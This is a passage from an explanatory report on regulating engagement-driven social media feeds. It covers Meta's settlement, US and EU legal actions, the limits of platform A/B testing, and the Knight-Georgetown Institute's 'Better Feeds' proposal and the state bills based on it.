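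The amount Meta pays also depends on its competitors. It will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years. Most of the $5 billion difference is due only if its rivals accept comparable limits and the larger ones make comparable payments, which gives the states a financial reason to make the limits apply across the industry.

### State laws and court orders

Utah passed a law in 2024 that would have switched off autoplay, endless scrolling and push notifications for minors, but a federal judge blocked it that September on free speech grounds. In 2025 Virginia passed a law setting a default limit of one hour a day per app for users under 16, though parents can change the limit. NetChoice, a technology trade association, sued over both laws.

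Several court decisions in 2026 went against the platforms. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and awarded $6 million. Both companies have appealed. In April, the highest court in Massachusetts decided that Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, does not bar the state's claims about Meta's design. On 5 August, in a case about a California law, a federal judge ruled that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech.

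New Mexico went to trial separately and won an order on 6 August that limits under-18 accounts on Meta's platforms to 90 hours a month. That averages about three hours a day, compared with two under the settlement. A monthly limit also lets a teenager scroll for eight hours on a Saturday, so it creates less of a stopping point on any given evening than a daily limit would.

### Europe's cases and proposed laws

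European regulators object more directly to endless feeds. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, the Commission argued that constantly rewarding users with new videos can put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false". In July, the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*.

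The Commission added findings about the protection of minors on TikTok in July and about "rabbit holes" on 6 November (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The November findings are about runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness or body image. The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

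This could prevent what researchers saw in their TikTok audit, where the app soon showed more of a rejected topic once it was watched again. It would be a far larger change than a break reminder, because viewing time is one of the few signals that every user gives. TikTok disputes the findings and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of annual turnover.

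The Commission has proposed two laws that would reach beyond the largest platforms: the KIDS Act in September and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes them as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is in force. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after entering into force (*The Digital Fairness Act*, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026).

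Article 17 of that proposal covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. It would mostly require companies to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered requiring the features to be off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, compares the result to cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the privacy rules. Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights, a campaign group that had asked for these features to be off by default in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026).

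In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to have to opt in to such features. This is weak evidence about the wider public, since people who answer consultations and favour regulation are not typical of it. The evidence on defaults is a better reason to expect few people to use an off switch, even if many would be glad to have these features off.

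Autoplay is the strongest candidate to turn off by default. Users who miss it could turn it back on with a tap, and the Netflix experiment suggests that many people would watch less without it. Endless scroll is harder to regulate because a rule would have to specify how long a page can be, and a company could comply by adding a "load more" button that people learn to press without thinking.

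## Why platforms seldom adopt these changes

Courts and legislators have forced some of these changes on platforms, but companies could make most of them voluntarily. Platforms normally require a ranking change to pass a test on a small share of users before they release it to everyone, and changes whose benefits appear quickly are more likely to pass.

### Two weeks to judge a change

A large platform may run thousands of tests a year. Staff give a random group of users the new ranking, keep another group on the current one, and compare clicks, posts viewed and perhaps some measures of quality. These launch tests usually last only a week or two. Other tests, called holdouts, measure the combined effect of many launches. Cunningham and colleagues say holdouts last 6 to 12 months, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which has spoken with designers and product managers, found that most platforms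 run no holdouts longer than a business quarter.

A short test can reject a change that would pay off later. Suppose a platform demotes clickbait, and activity per user immediately falls by 0.5 percent because people click less. But users are also less annoyed, so 1.8 percent of them leave each month instead of 2 percent. After two weeks, total activity is still 0.4 percent below the control group's, and a team judged on activity would drop the change. It breaks even after about two and a half months and is 2 percent ahead after a year. (These numbers are invented.)

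When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but up after three months. Its 2012 switch from ranking by clicks to ranking by a mix of clicks and watch time also reduced clicks at first but increased retention later.

When Facebook tested a feed with fewer quality filters, users saw about 0.4 percent more posts after one month but were less active after two years. Removing the filters against clickbait and pages full of ads had the biggest effect. A company that relied on the one-month result would have concluded that its quality filters were bad for business.

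Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens, and companies have more reason to publicise changes that succeeded than ones that never did. These examples also show that platforms sometimes wait. Most platforms now give quality substantial weight in their rankings, and workshop participants generally believed that many quality measures improve retention.

Short tests can also make bad changes look good. If a company tests 1,000 changes that do nothing, about 25 will show a statistically significant increase in activity by chance. Even when a change helps, picking the best results from many tests tends to exaggerate the benefit, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. One remedy is to choose the winner with half the data and measure its effect with the other half. A long holdout provides another check, but it is expensive because engineers have to keep the old system running,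 and a platform has room for only a few large holdouts at a time.

### Social benefits are too small for a routine test

Waiting longer helps only if the company can measure what it wants to improve. Ranking changes usually shift broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SD)² ≈ 15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)²

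The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

| Effect | People per group, one survey | People per group, surveyed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,600 | 600 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 2,500 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 7,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 63,000 |

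The last column shows the benefit of a baseline survey. People differ from one another far more than a new ranking changes any of them. If researchers survey the same people before and after the ranking changes, they can compare changes in answers, which removes most of the lasting differences between people. The required sample is then multiplied by 2 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between a person's two answers. The table assumes a correlation of 0.8, which reduces the sample to 40 percent of the size needed without a baseline. With a correlation below 0.5, comparing changes would require a larger sample than using the second survey alone.

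This helps explain how Stray and colleagues could detect an effect of 0.027 standard deviations with 9,386 people in total. With a single survey and two equal groups, they would have needed about 21,500 people per group.

If 2 percent of people respond, a platform has to ask 870,000 people to get 17,400 answers per group. A platform with a billion users can do this for one important change, but not for thousands of tests a year. An internal Facebook document described measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

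Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that a tenth of users changed by 0.5 and the rest did not change. If staff knew who those users were, they could detect the effect with about 63 people per group. Platforms therefore have good reason to test changes separately on teenagers, or on people who see an unusual amount of dieting or gambling content. YouTube researchers similarly designed a change to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5 percent of users most exposed to it.

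### What a test on individuals leaves out

Even a huge test can miss effects on creators. Suppose 1 percent of users get a ranking that cuts the reach of angry posts by a fifth. A politician with 100,000 followers has about 1,000 of them in the test, so an angry post that would have reached every follower loses about 200 views. The politician wouldn't notice a loss of 0.2 percent. If the platform launched the change for everyone, the same post would lose 20,000 views, and the politician might start writing differently.

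Experiments can also understate the effect of a new ranking because users influence each other. If people with the new ranking become less hostile and share fewer insults, their friends in the control group see fewer insults too. The control group then also improves, which shrinks the measured difference. Switching whole countries to the new ranking would capture more of these effects, but there are few countries to compare, and an election or war in one could distort the result.

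The effects that tests miss can matter to the company as well as to society. *Ranking by Engagement*, by the former Facebook economist Tom Cunningham, argues that Facebook alienated creators by letting copied posts spread, and that the good ones moved to Instagram, YouTube and other services. A two-week test on viewers would not have detected that loss.

### Four explanations for low adoption

Low adoption could be due to lost revenue, weak measurement, fear of political blame or a lack of user demand. Platforms have only partly followed the pattern that revenue alone would produce, which is to adopt whatever increases use and reject whatever reduces it.

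| Change | Effect on use | What large platforms have done |
|---|---|---|
| Demote clickbait | Often rises in the long run | Adopted widely |
| Use survey answers in ranking | Small rises in published tests | Adopted by several, with unknown weight |
| Demote abuse, nudity and hate speech | Often falls | Adopted widely, often by indirect means |
| Make the feed chronological | Falls | Offered mainly as an option |
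| Rank comments by diverse engagement | Rose slightly at Facebook | Not the main basis of Facebook's ranking |

Revenue is a good explanation for why platforms rarely adopt chronological defaults and firm time limits. In experiments, chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on platforms, and Meta accepted daily limits for teenagers only in a legal settlement. Demoting abuse can protect revenue even when it reduces use, because it satisfies advertisers and app stores. But revenue doesn't explain why Facebook made so little use of diverse engagement when ranking comments, even though it increased views.

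The Knight-Georgetown Institute sees the most promising experiments at companies that don't depend on ordinary advertising, which would support the revenue explanation. However, two of its main examples, LinkedIn and Hinge, also sell advertisements. Netflix has long earned most of its money from subscriptions, yet its engineers have used viewing time to judge new algorithms because it correlated strongly with retention. Subscriptions may therefore weaken the incentive to hold people's attention without removing it.

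The difficulty of measuring effects on polarization and well-being better explains why companies don't rank by them, even though they rank by clickbait scores. According to *Ranking by Engagement*, company leaders would accept fewer daily users for a while if they were confident of having more later. They give teams short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure. Once bonuses and promotions depend on those targets, staff have a personal reason to avoid changes that lower engagement this quarter.

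The best evidence that companies fear political blame is that they accept less accurate ranking to avoid seeming to judge content. When they want to show less misinformation or hate speech, they often demote posts with a sharing pattern that correlates with it, although a classifier for the content itself would make fewer mistakes. In 2020, Facebook told engineers working on its feed to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to talk about user preferences. Lost revenue and weak measurement do not explain that instruction well. Fear of blame may also help explain why Community Notes spread to other platforms, since users rather than the company decide which corrections appear.

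Companies have some reason to fear being accused of censorship. Foundation for Freedom Online's *Knight-Georgetown Institute Aims to ‘Reshape Information Environment’ With Litigation, Legislation* treats the institute's work on feed design as part of a "censorship industry". A ranking change affects who sees posts even though it deletes none, so companies can expect this accusation however carefully they design the change.

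Lack of demand is a reasonable explanation for weak controls. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that 1 to 10 percent of users opted out of its ranked feed. But low use of a control may also mean that it doesn't work. *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a Facebook user with health anxiety who asked for less distressing medical content more than 100 times and kept getting it. Lack of demand also can't explain why platforms don't build these proposals into their defaults, because companies constantly change defaults without being asked.

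Users don't always want what reformers want. *Ranking by Engagement* reports that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time", and that platforms have been disappointed by how much users like content the platforms consider sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues later concluded that survey answers usually correlate positively with quality, though companies can choose question wordings that produce this correlation.

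Revenue is the main obstacle to limits on use, measurement to ranking by social outcomes, and political fear to anything that resembles a judgment about content. Time spent on X rose in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and a company could repeat that experiment on its own app. If it found less polarization and no loss of use but still didn't launch the change, measurement and lost use would no longer be good explanations.

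### What "Better Feeds" would require

*Better Feeds*, published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute in March 2025, proposes changing these incentives by law. Its 16 authors include many people from the earlier workshops, among them Stray, Ovadya, Thorburn and Iyer. They want platforms to rank for "long-term value" rather than keep today's feeds or switch to chronological ones. They define long-term value as what users want on reflection, as shown by their settings, survey answers or predictions based on either.

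Under the proposal, platforms in the United States would offer everyone a feed based on long-term value and make it the default for minors. A company that doesn't know what has long-term value for minors would have to give them a non-personalised feed. Because companies profit from personalisation, this rule would give them a reason to find out what benefits young users. In countries where the law allows it, the long-term feed would be the default for everyone.

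Every platform would also have to start a new holdout each year, a group of users whose version of the product stays frozen for at least 12 months. It would have to publish how many people in the holdout and in the rest of the user base were still active after 1, 6 and 12 months. It would also have to survey both groups about their experiences, measure harms such as conflict, and let an independent auditor check the work.

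Companies would have to disclose which signals their ranking formulas weigh and how they judge the teams that build those formulas. They could report each signal's weight by quartile rather than exact value, but would first have to multiply it by the signal's standard deviation. Otherwise a company could cut the reported weight on viewing time to a sixtieth, without changing the feed, by measuring in seconds instead of minutes.

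### Weaknesses in the plan

Companies could manipulate the holdouts by no longer retraining the old models, which would make the frozen feed worse and the current one look better by comparison. The paper acknowledges this risk and therefore proposes that auditors inspect both systems.

A yearly holdout also shows only whether this year's changes helped. If last year's feed and this year's make people equally miserable, the two groups will look the same. Like a launch test, a holdout compares individual users, so it misses effects on creators and networks. It would still detect harm from changes like Facebook's removal of quality filters, if that harm appeared within a year.

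"Long-term value" is a loose standard. *Better Feeds* says companies need evidence of what users explicitly want, but it also lists daily active use as one possible measure of long-term value, and habit alone can raise daily active use. A law should therefore require at least one survey of regret or satisfaction, preferably with the same wording on every platform.

Holdouts would be much harder for small platforms. The proposal requires groups large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. If 70 percent of users normally stay for a year, that takes about 16,500 people on a platform with 100 million users, a negligible share. On a platform with 200,000 users, it takes about 18,000, or 9 percent of its users. Exempting small platforms would be sensible, since they also do less harm in total.

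Industry groups object that the government should not decide how feeds rank posts. Project DISCO's *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark* warned that an earlier Minnesota plan to rank posts by user-rated quality would effectively ban personalisation and could hurt minorities whose views others rated poorly. This warning is fair for a single quality score, but it applies less to *Better Feeds*, which lets each company choose its method and keep personalising.

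The constitutional objection is more serious. NetChoice argues that the Supreme Court has already held personalised feeds to be protected expression. The federal judge in the California case disagreed in August, calling minors' feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). That reasoning may not help *Better Feeds* much, because a feed that ranks posts by a company's idea of quality looks more like editorial judgment than one that mirrors clicks. A law dictating that judgment could therefore be easier to challenge. The institute itself says there is no guarantee its proposals would survive in court.

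### What legislatures did with it

The Knight-Georgetown Institute turned the report into a draft law, the *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025), and legislators in three states introduced bills based on it. An Alabama bill included the draft's sections on disclosure and user control but left out defaults and holdouts. It failed after its introduction, according to LegiScan's *AL HB171* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026) included long-term defaults and assessments, and went to a Senate committee in February. Minnesota legislators introduced similar bills in both chambers, according to the institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI's Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*.

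Illinois and Minnesota then passed different bills. The Illinois bill adjusts feeds and other features for minors according to an age that parents set on the device (NPR Illinois, *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children*, 2026). The Minnesota bill bans profile-based feeds, infinite scroll and autoplay for children under 16 from July 2027. It passed by 132 votes to 2 in the House and 66 to 0 in the Senate (Minnesota Reformer, *Walz signs bill enacting social media guardrails for Minnesota children*, 2026). NetChoice called it "constitutionally defective" and predicted that courts would block it. In September, California also banned personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s (Stanciuc, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, 2026).

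These are the blanket bans that *Better Feeds* argued against. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* defines a profile-based feed to include ranking based on a child's past activity, so a feed trained on what a 15-year-old says was worth watching would probably be illegal in Minnesota. The law appears to let a platform follow a request the child makes during the current session. Bans are easier to enforce than a duty to provide long-term value, which may be why they won such large majorities. But they give companies no reason to find out which personalised feeds would be good for children.

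Minnesota has a rule, older than *Better Feeds*, that could help with measurement. The Minnesota Statutes' *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires platforms to publish every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including its effect on how much users view or engage with content they consider low in quality. If companies comply fully, outsiders could see which changes improved quality and compare them with what the companies launched. But the rule doesn't require any test to last longer than two weeks, so outsiders could learn that a company rejected a change without learning whether it would have been worthwhile.
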